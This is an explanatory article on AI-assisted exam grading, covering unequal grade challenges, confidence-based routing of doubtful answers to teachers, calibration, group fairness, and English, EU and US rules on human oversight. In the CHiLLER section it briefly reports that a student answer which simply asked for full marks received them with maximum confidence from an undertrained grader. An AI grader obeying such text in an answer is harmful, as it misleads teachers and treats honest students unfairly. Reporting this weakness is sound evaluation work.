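Social class affects who challenges a grade at some universities but not at others. *Strategically Unequal* (2022) draws on interviews with 68 students at two public universities in the north-eastern United States. At the larger one, a research university, students from upper-middle-class families often thought a disappointing grade was unfair and tried to change it. One emailed a teaching assistant about a final exam and got the grade raised. Another received a C on a final paper, argued that the professor had misread the thesis, and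 was allowed to revise the paper after the semester ended. None of the working-class students interviewed there had ever challenged a grade. They usually assumed the professor was right, and some went to office hours to learn how to do better next time.

The study's definition of working-class excludes families where a parent has a four-year degree, so these students were also the first generation in their families to go to college. The sample was small and included only third- and fourth-year students, which leaves out those who had already dropped out.

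At the smaller university, which concentrates on teaching and caps most classes at 20 students, the social-class difference disappeared. Students from both backgrounds mostly accepted their grades and asked for help instead of contesting them. That is fairer between the two groups, but it doesn't get a wrong grade corrected.

There is less evidence on whether language affects who asks for a correction. The interviews left out students who had done most of their schooling outside the United States. Students have to make an appeal like the one at Bar-Ilan in writing, with reasons, which is harder in a second language. The Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers whose strong essays Gayed's model marked down would have faced this problem. Language can also cause the error itself, as in one Bar-Ilan appeal where a switch between Hebrew and English had garbled the student's answer.

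For school exams in England, exam boards accept requests for a review of marking only from schools and colleges, which need the student's consent, according to *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* from Ofqual, the exams regulator. There is an exception for private candidates. A student's chance of getting a second reading therefore depends partly on the school.

Private schools request reviews of exam results more often than state schools. In 2017, the education magazine Tes reported that private schools requested reviews for 8.1 per cent of their entries for GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, compared with 5.5 per cent for academies, a type of state school (*Independent schools successfully challenge more GCSE results*). For A-levels, taken at 18, private schools requested reviews for one entry in eight, compared with one in 13 for state schools and colleges (Scott,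 *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results than state schools*).

Tes found that private schools' requests succeeded more often than state schools', while Scott found no difference. Even equal success rates would suggest that state pupils miss out on some corrections because their schools don't request them. If state schools held back only their weakest cases, the requests they did send should succeed more often than those from private schools.

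Money may be part of the reason. In a survey reported in Tes' *Revealed* (2025), state schools in the most deprived areas were six times as likely as private schools to pay for reviews themselves rather than charge families. A school that pays has to weigh the cost of a failed request against its other spending in each doubtful case, much as Texas districts do.

### How unequal requests widen a gap

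Some groups of students receive more wrong scores than others. When those groups also complain less, the two differences multiply. In the following illustration, the software gives scores that are too low to 15 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B, and makes no other errors. Teachers catch 60 per cent of the errors in both groups. Students contest 40 per cent of the remaining errors in Group A and 20 per cent in Group B, and every justified complaint succeeds.

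| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong scores from the software | 150 | 300 |
| Errors that teachers catch | 90 | 180 |
| Errors that teachers miss | 60 | 120 |
| Errors that students contest | 24 | 24 |
| Residual errors | 36 (3.6%) | 96 (9.6%) |

Group B starts with twice as many wrong scores as Group A and has 2.7 times as many after corrections. Yet the school receives 24 justified complaints from each group. An administrator who looked for unfairness by comparing the number of complaints would conclude that the software treats the groups alike.

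Better checking by teachers reduces the number of students affected but not the ratio between the groups. If teachers caught 80 per cent of the errors, 18 students in Group A and 48 in Group B would still have a wrong score, so Group B would still have 2.7 times as many. If Group B complained as often as Group A, its uncorrected errors would fall from 96 to 72. Reducing the software's error rate for Group B to 15 per cent would do more, leaving 48.

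The most effective remedy is to treat a complaint as a sign that other scores may be wrong. If the errors share a cause, as they did at Bar-Ilan and in the Massachusetts exam, one justified complaint from either group can lead to a correction for everyone. Other errors still have to be found one at a time.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the scores are right. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports that a programming course with 24 students had no regrade requests on four assessments graded with AI help. At Bar-Ilan's rate of one appeal for every 20 grades, the course would have had about five. The scores may have been better, or the students may have been less inclined to ask. The seven who answered a survey rated their comfort with requesting a regrade at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the other 17 may have felt differently.

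### Telling students how the grader works

Students who don't trust a grader may change how they write for it. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wrongly believed that an automatic grader only looked for keywords, and often answered badly as a result. Their randomised trial tested whether an explanation would help. Students in an introductory computing course at a large American university described in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded the descriptions and suggested improvements.

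The 81 students in one group first read that the developers had tested the grader on real student answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it judged the overall meaning and did not look for particular words. They then took a short quiz on what they had read. With each question, they also saw how accurate the grader had been on past answers and how many answers that figure was based on. The 74 students in the other group learned only that an AI would grade them.

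| Average rating, from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree) | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I would like this grader to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. The explanation made students think the grader was more accurate but did not make them more willing to let it grade their exams. Both groups were already fairly willing, which left little room for an increase. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students may have felt safe because the course already used automatic grading and allowed appeals. Staff also checked automated exam scores. Several students said that the AI was fine for practice but that a person should verify grades that count.

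The trial did not test whether the explanation helped students recognise a wrong score. The explanation could make this harder if students who think a grader is accurate are slower to question it. The statement also advised students to try rewording rejected answers, because the grader was occasionally wrong. That advice is practical when attempts are unlimited, but it leaves students to work around the grader's errors.

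The explanation didn't remove the main complaint either. Among students who wrote about a bad experience, 26 per cent of those who got the explanation said the grader was too strict, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't get it.

Experience may build more trust than an explanation. The Bar-Ilan students were sceptical of the AI exam at first and rated it more favourably after taking it twice, although by then they also knew what to expect.

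### What students gain

Many students like AI feedback. In the Passau survey, the 50 students who had their exams marked by both a person and three AI systems gave the human marking 1.94 stars overall and the AI systems between 3.57 and 4.13. They also found the AI's grades easier to understand. When asked who should mark in future, 68 per cent chose AI alone and 16 per cent a person alone. Among 31 students who had not submitted their work to the AI, 41 per cent chose each option.

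The human marking used for comparison was weak. One student got four short comments on a 14-page answer, and another got two one-word comments. The ratings also measure how useful the students found the marking, and a detailed, well-organised comment can still be wrong. The students' most serious complaint was that the AI systems kept too closely to the model solution and sometimes marked a defensible alternative as wrong. Their other main complaint was length. One correction ran to almost 17 pages, and another student said that a correction longer than the exam answer took more time to work through than a short, poor one.

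Speed is the other attraction. Bar-Ilan students received their grade and written comments the day after the exam. Orgill and colleagues asked students in their trial how the grader could help them learn. About a third of those who answered mentioned fast feedback, and nearly half mentioned feedback on their own answer. One student liked being able to get help when studying late at night.

Practice with this kind of feedback can improve students' work. Orgill and colleagues cite a study of students writing mathematical proofs. A GPT model identified which part of the rubric a proof had missed, and the software returned a comment that people had written in advance. Students who used it scored 11 per cent higher than those who did not, although only about half said they were satisfied. In the code-reading trial, students did not score measurably higher on a test after the exercise than on one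 before it. Each test had only five questions and the exercise was a single short session, so the trial could easily have missed a small gain.

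## Sending only the doubtful answers to a person

Checking every score uses up much of the time that grading software saves, and waiting for students to complain leaves many errors uncorrected. Routing is a compromise in which the software scores every answer and estimates how likely each score is to be wrong. A person regrades the answers with high estimates, replacing the software's scores, and the rest go out unchecked.

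### When a review is worth the time

A simple rule sets the cut-off. Let p be the chance that a score is wrong, L the cost of leaving a wrong score uncorrected, and c the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

p × L > c

The time a review takes and the harm of a wrong score can be compared if both are measured in minutes. L is then the number of minutes a school would spend to spare one student a wrong score, which is a matter of judgement. If a review takes 6 minutes and the school sets L at 60, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error, p, is above 6/60, or 10 per cent. An unchecked answer with a 20 per cent chance of error has an expected loss of 12 minutes, twice the time a review takes. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 3 minutes.

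Suppose software scores 1,000 answers. The chance of error is 3 per cent for 700 of them, 12 per cent for 200 and 50 per cent for 100, so we would expect 95 wrong scores.

| Answers reviewed | Review time (minutes) | Wrong scores left | Their cost at 60 each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| The 100 most doubtful | 600 | 45 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| All those above 10% (300) | 1,800 | 21 | 1,260 | 3,060 |
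| All 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

The figures in the table are for reviewers who correct every error they see. If they correct only 60 per cent, each review removes fewer errors on average, so the cut-off rises from 10 to about 17 per cent.

L also depends on what the score is for. On a practice quiz, a school might set L at 10 minutes, and only answers more likely wrong than right would need a review. For an answer that could decide whether a student passes, L might be 240 minutes, which would lower the cut-off to 2.5 per cent. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reassess the writing of every student who fails the AI-scored part of the state exam, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. This would amount to setting a very high L for failing students. Like the automatic rescoring in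 Texas, it would miss cases where a score that was too high let a student pass.

### Whether the software's confidence can be trusted

The rule works only if p is about right. If the software estimated a 6 per cent chance of error for the 200 answers where the true chance is 12 per cent, all 200 would go out unchecked, and the total in the example would rise from 3,060 to 3,300 minutes.

Grading software usually gives its confidence that a score is right, which is 1 − p. The software is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the scores it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the scores into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more scores:

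ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of scores in a band and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 scores have an average confidence of 95 per cent, but only 51 of them (85 per cent) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70 per cent, and 28 of them (70 per cent) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. A perfect ECE is zero, and researchers often accept anything below 0.1.

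Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open models on chemistry, electronics and school science answers. The models judged whether each answer met a single rubric item. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, had it grade the answer five times and counted how often the verdicts agreed, and took the probability it gave to "yes" or "no" when it wrote its verdict.

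Asking the model how confident it was worked best, with an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated grading and 0.235 for the probabilities. Repeated grading cost five times as much and singled out few doubtful answers, because all five verdicts agreed 89.5 per cent of the time. The Brussels mathematics graders had the same problem with their five scores. Confidence figures from all three methods were mostly too high. The models were right on roughly 70 to 78 per cent of answers, but 86 per cent of the figures from repeated grading and the probabilities were above 0.8.

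Routing needs a model that reports higher confidence for right scores than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time and always reports 75 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a teacher choose which answers to read. For the larger models in the test, a right verdict had higher self-reported confidence than a wrong one only about 61 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

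If a school accepted errors in at most 10 per cent of the unchecked verdicts, the larger models could on average grade only 31 per cent of the school science answers, 17 per cent of the electronics answers and 4 per cent of the chemistry answers without a person checking them. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody had trained them on the courses they were grading.

### Correcting overconfidence

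A common correction is temperature scaling. The model gives each possible mark g a raw score z_g, and a formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

P(g) = exp(z_g / T) / Σ exp(z_h / T)

The sum runs over all the possible marks h, and T is the "temperature". Suppose the raw scores for three possible marks are 4, 2 and 0. The first mark then has a probability of 87 per cent with T = 1 and 67 per cent with T = 2. The software awards that mark either way, but with less confidence when T = 2. To choose T, researchers try many values on answers that a teacher has already graded and keep the value that gives the lowest ECE.

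Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) used this method at Stockholm University in *CHiL(L)Grader*, on a small open model they had trained on graded answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.270 to 0.094 for a data mining course and from 0.097 to 0.046 for engineering questions. It barely changed for elementary science, where it was already 0.089. The correction raised the data mining model's confidence and lowered that of the other two, so a single temperature would not have suited all three.

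The software accepted 35 per cent of a batch of 131 data mining answers and sent the rest to a person. Its agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.88 on the answers it accepted and 0.54 on those it sent on, so it was mostly accepting the answers it scored well. On one set of engineering answers, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the share it accepted from 90 to 45 per cent and raised the QWK on those answers from 0.67 to 0.84.

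According to the paper's summary, the software graded at expert level, a QWK of at least 0.80, on 35 to 65 per cent of answers across the three subjects. The detailed results don't support that for elementary science, where the software had to grade questions that were not in its training data. After successive rounds of corrections, the QWK on accepted answers was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72. In the second round, that was hardly better than the 0.33 on rejected answers. No teacher took part, because the researchers used existing grades as the corrections.

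Another approach, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible scores instead of a confidence figure. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to essays. The software scores a set of essays that already have human scores, and the researchers note how improbable it rated each true score. They then set a limit on improbability that at most, say, 10 per cent of those essays exceed. For a new essay, the software lists every score within the limit, and the list has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true score. A school could release the score when the list has one entry and send the essay to a teacher when it has several.

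The guarantee holds on average, over essays like those used to set the limit. It would still hold if the list contained the true score for 95 per cent of essays by three quarters of the students but only 75 per cent of essays by the rest.

### What CHiLLER caught and what it missed

CHiLLER is the Stockholm group's later system, described in November 2026. Raikote and colleagues tested it on a spring 2025 data mining exam that people had already graded. They fixed the cut-off at a confidence of 0.50 before the test. The software sent 29 of 180 answers, or 16.1 per cent, to the teacher. Those 29 included 9 of the 12 large errors, meaning scores at least two marks away from the teacher's. Choosing 29 answers at random would have caught about two.

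| Confidence cut-off | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors caught | Large errors missed | All wrong scores missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 | 46 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 | 17 |

The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates and counts every score that differed from the teacher's, even by one mark. At the 0.50 cut-off, the teacher would see 19 of the 46 wrong scores, or 41 per cent. The headline figure of 75 per cent applies only to the large errors.

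The missing quarter is three answers. Each score was wrong by at least two marks and had a confidence of 0.50 or more, so under this system no teacher would check it and only the student could notice the mistake.

Twelve large errors are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 43 to 95 per cent. The exam had about 22 answers to each question, all from one master's course, and the software had already learned from other answers to the same exam. The test supports the claim that routing finds large errors much better than random selection, but a school can't assume that routing would catch three in four.

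The replay also counts an error as caught when the answer reaches the teacher, whether or not the teacher would have corrected it. CHiLLER's screen shows the teacher the software's mark and highlights the words that influenced it, which may lead some teachers to defer to the mark.

The p × L rule can help judge the cut-off. At 0.50, the software sends an answer to a person only when its mark is more likely wrong than right. If a review takes 6 minutes, this cut-off makes sense only if an uncorrected error is about as bad as 12 minutes of lost time. That may be reasonable for an error of one mark but is low for a large one. Raising the cut-off to 0.60 would add 24 reviews, or 144 minutes, and catch two more large errors and eight more small ones. If a large error is as bad as 60 lost minutes and a small one as bad as 6, the extra reviews prevent the equivalent of 168 lost minutes and are just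 worth doing.

A student could also try to keep an answer from being sent to a person. When Raikote and colleagues tested an answer that simply asked for full marks, a version of the grader with too little training on the course gave it full marks with maximum confidence.

### Finding errors that the software is sure about

To find out how many errors get past the routing, people have to check some of the answers that the software accepted. A random sample is good for estimating the error rate but poor at catching individual errors. In the CHiLLER test, a random check of 15 of the 151 accepted answers would have had about a one in four chance of finding at least one of the three large errors. Even if all 15 scores had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 18 per cent.

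A sample can also reveal an error that affects many students. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an audit of chat-based exams in which GPT-5.2 had updated each student's grade after every turn. A second model, Claude Fable 5, regraded all the finished transcripts, and the comparison showed that the original grader had been too generous with the top grade. The difference remained when GPT-5.2 regraded the complete transcripts, so it came from the turn-by-turn method, not the model. The original grader seems to have given too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions.

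The two authors then each regraded the same ten transcripts without seeing the machine's grades. One was more generous than both machine regrades. The other, who had written the rubric, was stricter and closer to the machine regrades. Ten transcripts and two graders who disagreed were not enough to settle where the top grade should begin, but the comparison identified a fault that the course could fix for everyone.

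Other systems choose the answers to review without relying on the grader's confidence. Sapkota and Murshed propose, but haven't tested, a second pass in which a model compares answers in small random groups, flags similar reasoning that received different scores, and ranks the flagged cases for the instructor by severity and effect on the score. Avalon, a 2025 system that Raikote and colleagues list, sends the instructor the items that students dispute. That can catch errors the grader was confident about, but only for students willing to complain.

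Christodoulou and Wheadon review the largest disagreements between human and AI judges. This can also catch errors that the AI does not flag as doubtful, but people must judge some of the work that the software could have handled alone.

### How states divide the work

State exams use several of these methods on a much larger scale.

| State exam | What a person scores | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
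| Texas reading and writing, spring 2024 | Random sample, low-confidence answers and unusual answers | 28% |
| New Jersey, 2026 plan | Flagged answers, such as unusual or borderline ones | 25% |
| Massachusetts essays, grades 3–8 | A check on the engine's scores, plus any essay the engine can't score | 10%, plus those essays |
| Massachusetts essays, grade 10 | Every essay, alongside the engine | 100% |

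In Texas, about 10 per cent of all answers were picked at random to go to a person, 16 per cent went because of low confidence in the scoring engine's result and 2 per cent because they looked unusual. Cambium, the company that runs the engine, fitted a separate statistical model to answers with human scores to estimate how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. It ranks all answers by this estimate and sends the lowest tenth to a person. The low-confidence share reached 16 per cent because Cambium refitted the engine after the exam, and both versions flagged answers.

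The Texas Education Agency says low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. Unlike the teacher using CHiLLER, the people who score these answers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them.

The method finds mismatches between engine and human scores better than chance, but it misses many. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report, the engine's score on short-answer questions differed from the human one for 12.9 per cent of the random sample and 27.5 per cent of the low-confidence answers. Based on those averages, the low-confidence answers contained about 35 per cent of all the mismatches and the random sample another 10 per cent, so more than half of the mismatched answers kept the engine's score. CHiLLER, which also sent 16 per cent of answers to a person, caught 41 per cent of its mismatches.

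When the engine and a person disagree, the engine isn't always wrong. Two people also disagreed on about 15 per cent of the short answers in the random sample, and on 21 per cent of the low-confidence ones. Routing sends people the answers they find hardest to score consistently, so Texas has a second person read a quarter of the routed short answers and all of the routed essays.

Texas sends a fixed share of answers to a person, so it reviews some that hardly need it and leaves out others that do. Among low-confidence answers, the engine matched the human score 95 per cent of the time on one grade 9 question, but only 60 per cent of the time on a grade 10 question. If a review takes 6 minutes and L is 60, the rule would skip the low-confidence answers to the grade 9 question. For the grade 10 question, it would probably send well over the least confident tenth.

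Some unusual answers are made up mostly of words that did not appear in the engine's training sample. The engine sends these to people, who gave at least 97 per cent of them a zero. On one grade 3 question, people scored 12,618 such answers. The agency's report suggests that the engine could stop sending them to people.

New Jersey's contractor is also Cambium, which assumed the 25 per cent in its proposal for the tests that began in spring 2026. That plan involves more human scoring than the previous year's exams, when the engine alone scored about 90 per cent of essays. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, told Government Technology that he is comfortable with software scoring about 80 per cent of the writing, because the systems still need human backup.

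If the 10 per cent check by Massachusetts DESE, the state education department, uses a random sample, it will include about one in ten of the engine's errors. The Texas routes together reach nearly half of the short-answer mismatches, with just under three times as many human scores. The Massachusetts check is mainly used to monitor the engine, but in 2025 it did not uncover the faulty essay scores before the preliminary results went out. It now has more to cover, as a newer DESE page describes automated scoring for "extended-response" questions as well as essays.

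In grade 10, a person reads every essay, including those the engine scores wrongly with high confidence. New Jersey began using a similar system around 2016, in which a second person read the essay if the human and automated scores were far apart. Having a person read every essay protects students best, but it saves only the cost of a second human reader.

### When routing protects one group better than another

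Sending only the doubtful answers to a person can treat two groups unequally even if the software makes as many errors in one group as in the other. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 answers, and the software sends 200 from each to a person, who corrects every error in them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the software | 100 | 100 |
| Answers sent to a person | 200 | 200 |
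| Errors among them | 75 | 50 |
| Residual errors | 25 | 50 |

The software makes errors at the same rate for both groups, and a person reads the same share of each group's answers. But routing catches 75 per cent of Group A's errors and 50 per cent of Group B's, so Group B ends up with twice as many wrong scores. This happens when the software more often assigns high confidence to its mistakes on Group B's answers.

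Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in five tests outside education, including photographs, chest X-rays and online comments. They had the software withhold its answer when its confidence was low and compared accuracy between groups on the answers it gave. Average accuracy rose in all five tests, but for the group with the lowest accuracy it rose less than for the others or fell. In one test, the software judged how one sentence related to another. When it answered only the half of the cases on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the weakest group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next weakest, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

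The cause was usually a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so software can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid, and then confidently report no fluid in a patient who has it but hasn't yet been given a tube. Grading software could similarly learn to look for long sentences or a wide vocabulary. It would then confidently give a low score to a plainly written essay with a strong argument, and the essay would not be sent to a person. None of the five tests involved grading, so they show how the gap can arise but not how large it would be in a school.

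The nearest test in education, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), also looked at a different task, predicting pupils' answers using data from the learning platform Eedi. The software withheld a fifth of its predictions. The share withheld was 19 to 22 per cent for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it rose with age, from 15–18 per cent in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29 per cent in Years 9 to 11. The researchers do not regard this rise as unfair, because no group's share was out of line with how hard its answers were to predict. But even when groups have similar shares of predictions withheld, the software may have caught different shares of their errors, as Groups A and B illustrate.

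The Texas figures also don't show whether routing protects every group equally well. The technical report breaks down the engine's accuracy by sex, ethnicity, family income and language status only for the random sample. In that sample, the engine met the agency's standards on every question for most groups, but missed them on one short-answer question for boys and for pupils still learning English. To compare how well routing protects each group, the agency would have to calculate what share of each group's errors the low-confidence route caught, which it already has the data to do.

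### Audits and separate cut-offs

A random audit can reveal unequal routing because it includes answers on which the software was confident. In the illustration, 3.1 per cent of Group A's accepted answers and 6.3 per cent of Group B's have a wrong score. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, an audit would need about 700 accepted answers from each group. At 6 minutes each, checking them would take 140 hours, which is more than most schools could manage. Texas already scores more than 900,000 randomly chosen answers by hand each spring, so the extra work there would mainly be the analysis.

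After an audit finds a gap, a school or agency could set a stricter cut-off for Group B, so that a person reviews more of its answers. Reviewers would find fewer errors per extra answer, because the software has already sent them the most doubtful ones. In the CHiLLER test, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 took 12 more reviews for each extra large error caught. At that rate, catching another 25 of Group B's errors would take 300 more reviews, or 30 hours, on top of the 20 hours for the first 200.

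Separate cut-offs also require giving the routing software each student's group, though the grader itself doesn't need it. Some parents will still object to different rules for different groups, and membership is often unclear, as with a pupil who has just left an English-language support programme. A stricter cut-off for everyone avoids these problems but adds reviews for Group A, which needs them less.

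Neither kind of cut-off helps if the software's confidence has little to do with whether it is right. In one of the tests by Jones and colleagues, which used photographs of celebrities, the software became less accurate on the weakest group as it answered fewer cases. Sending more of that group's doubtful cases to a person would have left the confident mistakes in place. When the software was first trained to be about equally accurate for every group, withholding low-confidence answers improved accuracy for all of them. This requires training data labelled by group, which exam agencies may have but a teacher with a chatbot won't.

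The alternative is to have people score all of a group's work, as Texas does for its Spanish-language tests. This removes the risk of wrong machine scores given with high confidence, but it costs the most per answer, and the students' scores still depend on how consistently people grade.

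## Rules on who must check and who must answer for a score

Regulators and lawmakers in England and the European Union have written rules on how many AI scores exam agencies and schools must have a person check, while American states mostly settle this in their own plans and contracts. Nearly all of these rules require a person to take part in scoring, but few limit how many scores may be wrong.

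### England: a person must judge

Exam boards in England may not let AI decide a student's mark on its own. Ofqual, the exams regulator, told every awarding organisation this in September 2023 and explained why in an April 2024 policy paper (Ofqual, 2024). Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and it took the precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in AI marks could make results unfair. The policy applies to about 240 awarding organisations, which issue some 11 million certificates a year.

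On 16 July 2026, Ofqual published a new version of its approach to regulating AI that puts more weight on innovation and growth. It told the sector that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, the association for teachers of deaf children.

Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023) explains that the rule follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person, whether they are marking work or reviewing marks. A person must therefore also review any mark that a student contests. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves as well as to exams. Computer marking that follows a fixed answer key written by experts is allowed, because Ofqual doesn't count it as AI.

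The rules are less clear about how much a person must do. The policy paper rules out AI as the "sole marker". Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, goes further in one passage and says that AI as "a sole or primary marker" would not comply. If software marks every script and examiners then confirm the marks, the software is not the sole marker, but it is arguably the primary one. Williamson says regulators still have to decide how much human involvement accountability requires.

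Ofqual is more comfortable with the reverse arrangement, in which examiners mark and software looks for marks that seem wrong. No AI mark can sway the examiner, but the exam board still pays for all the human marking, so the arrangement improves accuracy without saving money.

Students can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, but Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) argues that AI can make this harder, because the software may give an unreliable explanation of its mark or none at all. The e-Assessment Association, which represents companies and exam bodies that use assessment technology, wants faster progress. Its paper *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers also get tired and their standards drift, and calls oversight part of responsible use "rather than a reason to avoid innovation". It cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than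 91 per cent of answers and passed the doubtful ones to people. As the routing tests showed, an agreement rate like this doesn't reveal how many of the wrong marks reached a person.

City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from a large vocational awarding body, makes assessors fully accountable for marks and feedback even when they use AI. The teacher who accepts a wrong suggestion, not the company that sold the software, is therefore responsible for it.

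### Universities and academic judgement

University students in England and Wales usually can't overturn a mark by arguing that the work deserved more. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints that universities have not resolved, from ruling on matters of academic judgement. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* quotes OIA guidance that marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally fall under academic judgement, but that the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure and evidence of bias do not.

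It can be hard to tell a challenge to a marker's academic judgement from a request to check for an error. In the OIA's *Academic appeal* (2024), a student who had failed a practical healthcare exam said the feedback described somebody else's performance and asked the university to check for a mix-up. The university refused, calling this a challenge to the marker's academic judgement. The OIA found the student's complaint justified.

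Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could weaken this protection. The rule covers an expert's opinion of the work, so it applies only if an expert formed one. A student can't dispute the opinion but can dispute whether an expert formed it, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. Having an academic approve the AI's mark may not be enough, since it is doubtful that the academic made a judgement without properly rethinking the work. If the academic does rethink it properly, the university saves little time.

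No ruling has settled who must check an AI-assisted score or answer for it. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a related complaint from an MBA student, who relied on a detection tool as evidence that AI had partly written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied using AI. According to Dickinson, the OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's own account than to the tool, and it did not uphold the complaint. A university that openly uses AI to mark could not rely on the same denial. OIA casework includes few complaints about AI, and almost all of them concern students accused of misusing it.

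A university could reasonably reply to Dickinson that an academic who reads an essay, considers the AI's mark and agrees with it has still formed an opinion, just as a second marker does after seeing the first mark. The dispute would then depend on evidence, most of which the university holds. Notes that the marker made before opening the AI's report would strongly support the university's case, but a log showing that the marker approved a 3,000-word essay after 40 seconds would seriously weaken it.

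Even a student who won would probably have the work re-marked by a person rather than be given a higher mark. The wait can also be long. A student normally has to finish the university's own procedure before going to the OIA, which received more than 4,000 complaints in 2025 and closed most within six months, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Students also need to know that AI was involved. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report from England's university regulator, the Office for Students, describes effective practice as checking the quality of AI-supported feedback and telling students where and how staff used AI. This is only advice, but a university that follows it gives students the fact that Dickinson's argument depends on.

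### The European Union: high-risk software and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act lists software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list. Article 14 requires developers to design such software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and disregard, override or stop it. Under Article 26, the school or agency that uses the software must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

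The Act identifies the problem seen among the Greek teachers, but it sets no standard for solving it, such as how long a teacher should spend on a script or what share of errors the teacher should catch. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings also showed that awareness has limits.

None of these duties applies to grading software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote of 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July.

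The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require human involvement in high-risk systems, but adding a human reviewer doesn't take a school's system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks and gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies, which is close to the use Ofqual favours.

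Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can become its legal provider, with the duties of a developer. A school that officially adopts an ordinary chatbot for grading could therefore be required to do testing and paperwork that it has no means of doing.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a final exam would probably count as such an effect, but failing a practice quiz would not. Exceptions include explicit consent and a law that authorises the decision, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

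The word "solely" makes this right easy to avoid, because the right doesn't cover decisions in which a person takes a real part, though a token approval is not enough. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. That ruling might apply when a teacher approves every AI score without checking it. Britain loosened its own version of the right in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which the test is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement.

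### The United States: promises about shares

Federal law requires state tests to be valid and reliable but doesn't set how many answers a person must read. States mostly promise that people will check a certain share. In Massachusetts, people check 10 per cent of essays. The New Jersey contractor's proposal assumes a figure of 25 per cent of answers but doesn't guarantee it. Neither figure commits the state to finding a given share of the errors.

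Texas has pledged to stop the scoring engine and rescore answers when its scores differ too much from those of human scorers, which is closer to a promise about results. The pledge covers average agreement, which can look normal even when a fault makes a small number of scores wrong, as happened in Massachusetts.

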